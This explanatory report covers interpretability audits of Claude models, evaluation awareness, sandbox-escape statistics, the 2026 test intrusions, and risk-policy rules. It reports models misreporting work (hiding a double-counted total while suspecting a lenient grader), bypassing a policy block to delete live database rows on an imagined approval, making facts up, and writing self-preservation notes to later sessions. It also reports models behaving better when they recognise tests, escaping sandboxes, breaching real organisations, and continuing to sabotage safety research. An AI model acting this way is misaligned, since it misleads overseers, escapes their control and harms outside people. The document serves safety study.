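For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had a tool that describes activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

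text = verbalizer(h), and ĥ = reconstructor(text)

Both start as copies of the model under inspection. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The text therefore has to carry information about the activation, but the training doesn't directly reward it for being readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

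In the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool found cases, including one in a blackmail test, in which the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. According to MarketNews' *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic article, such signs appeared in test transcripts even when the model almost never mentioned testing, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. That low rate serves as a control, because a tool that falsely reported suspicion would probably have done so in real conversations too.

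The tool also helped diagnose other safety-relevant behaviour in Opus 4.6. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents that used it did better than the alternatives and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This is a stronger result than in the 2025 auditing game, where searching the training data was key.

In April, Anthropic extended its internal checks to the training process with Claude Mythos Preview. It monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning and analysed cases of overly aggressive behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, lists some of the features involved, such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It also describes a search for the features that most influenced the model's behaviour, using gradients to estimate each feature's effect.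 This improves on ranking features by how much their activation rose, but it does not trace how the features connect.

Claude Opus 4.7 was released later the same month. All Things How, citing the system card, reported that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the model's main behavioural audit mentioned testing. But suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests increased deception more than it had in earlier models. A model that rarely mentions tests may therefore depend more on recognising them than one that mentions them often.

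The account of Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July 2026, shows what the verbalizer can find. Anthropic gave its descriptions to an investigating agent based on Claude and told the agent to look for mismatches between the model's activations and what it wrote. Another Claude model grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. The main themes were:

- treating a task as a graded test;
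- awareness that an action was destructive or went beyond the request;
- suspicion that a user was trying to manipulate the model;
- awareness that it was making facts up;
- notes to its own later sessions as a form of self-preservation;
- belief in a permission that no user had given.

In one case, the model was auditing expenses under two overlapping rules that would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. For those same tokens, the verbalizer produced "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. In another case, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround. Just before that, the verbalizer produced text about an approval that appeared nowhere in the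 conversation.

These cases would be hard to understand from the replies alone, but they do not give an error rate, because the agent read mainly transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning and had instructions to find discrepancies. The activations also came from an earlier snapshot, so some of the findings may not apply to the released model. Anthropic says it did not regard the notes about self-preservation as concerning in themselves. It does not mention any change to training or to the release in its account of the white-box work.

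### Good behaviour that may depend on recognising a test

A model that recognises tests can distort both ordinary evaluations and internal ones, since researchers usually collect activations while the model is taking a test. If a is the share of test cases that a model recognises, its measured rate of misconduct is

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

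Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of test cases as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real. Its measured misbehaviour rate will be 2% in testing, but the rate will be close to 10% in real use, where the model seldom classifies a case as a test.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it examined Opus 5, and Anthropic printed its findings in the system card. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of the main trials. But when asked to tell a real record of use from an artificial copy, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 86% for Opus 4.8. The institute therefore did not treat Opus 5's good results as proof of how it would behave in use.

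The problem has grown with Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two configurations of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' real behaviour harder to predict.

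Anthropic also looked for internal evidence that the model suspected it was being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked test recognition to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), compared the results with those of earlier models. In a separate test, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox.

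| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for test recognition | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's greater suspicion of being tested is unlikely to explain most of the fall in sandbox escapes, because Opus 5.5 escaped far less often than Mythos 5.1 despite scoring about the same for test recognition. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from different sets of tests.

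cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one. The inhibition experiments on Sonnet 4.5 provided an estimate of this kind, and a score of 43% does not, because it counts how often recognition seemed to matter and not how much worse the model would otherwise have behaved.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a tentative outside estimate of how much knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour. In a task that invited cheating, adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment measured the behaviour of agents reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and an explicit announcement does not have the same effect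 as a suspicion the model forms by itself. Even so, the difference between the two versions is large enough that a developer comparing them on tests the models can recognise could badly overestimate the improvement.

### The intrusions disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), added that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

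The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

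It would be unfair to judge the internal checks by whether they predicted these events, because they were not meant to. The intrusions in the July disclosure depended partly on mistakes in the test set-up, which no inspection of a model's activations could reveal. The white-box work on Sonnet 4.5 dealt mainly with whether the model recognized tests. The checks on Mythos Preview were more relevant because they examined features for bypassing security, but Mythos Preview was not one of the models that broke in. The findings on Opus 5 suggest that a model can represent an action as out of scope and carry it out anyway. However, they came from ordinary agent work and did not include an estimate of how often a model would attack an outside system.

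Behavioural testing had produced a relevant warning about Mythos 5. When the UK institute placed models partway through an attempt to compromise safety research, Mythos 5 actively continued the attempt 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 0.1% for Opus 5. Sabotaging research differs from breaking into a stranger's network, but both involve continuing an action the model should have stopped.

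The incidents, which arose outside the screen, changed Anthropic's formal judgement of risk. In June, Anthropic (2026) had described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "very low", and it gave Opus 5 the same rating on 24 July. The earlier internal findings had not changed that rating. By 1 September, the rating had risen to "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The incidents also led Anthropic to broaden its tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new scenarios modelled on real incidents, along with longer tasks and impossible ones.

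### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind studies discussed earlier do not provide a comparable record of internal checks on released models. OpenAI's persona study mostly examined models that its researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and Google DeepMind compared versions of Gemini using only their replies. Neither study describes using a model's activations to decide whether to release it. The companies may run internal checks that they do not publish.

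### When a modified model must be tested again

Anthropic's scaling policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to include a rule about modifications. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 quotes the policy as requiring a comprehensive assessment of any new or existing model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation) on automated tests in risky subjects, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The policy required no further testing for models below both thresholds.

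This rule would not have caught most of the faults in the earlier cases. Training on a few thousand examples of bad medical advice can make a model misaligned in an afternoon without making it more capable, and an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o might also have stayed below the thresholds. The rule covered only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic could test more than it required. Sonnet 4.5 fell below the thresholds, but Anthropic still ran automated tests for dangerous abilities and the white-box audit.

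The policy has since changed. According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release and explains how the new model affects its overall assessment of risk. It tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For models that do not advance the frontier of capability, it may skip some of the more laborious work, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier.

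The description lists four sources of evidence for capability assessments: automated evaluations, trials with people, expert red-teaming (attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour) and assessments by outside organisations. It does not list inspection of the model's internals. The white-box work appears in a different part of the card, where Anthropic asks how far it can trust its behavioural tests. A commitment tied to model releases also does not specify how much testing a smaller update needs if the developer does not release it as a new model.

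Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU code, as published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Developers who adopt it agree to update their risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to think that a change, such as further post-training that alters a model's capabilities, has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. The code covers modifications more directly than Anthropic's old thresholds did, but it relies on developers to notice important changes.

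The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and gives examples such as benchmarks, red-teaming and test models. It does not specifically require a developer to inspect activations, features or circuits, so a developer can currently meet its testing requirements by examining only a model's replies. If white-box audits became standard practice, as Anthropic recommended in 2025, regulators might come to expect them under the state-of-the-art requirement.
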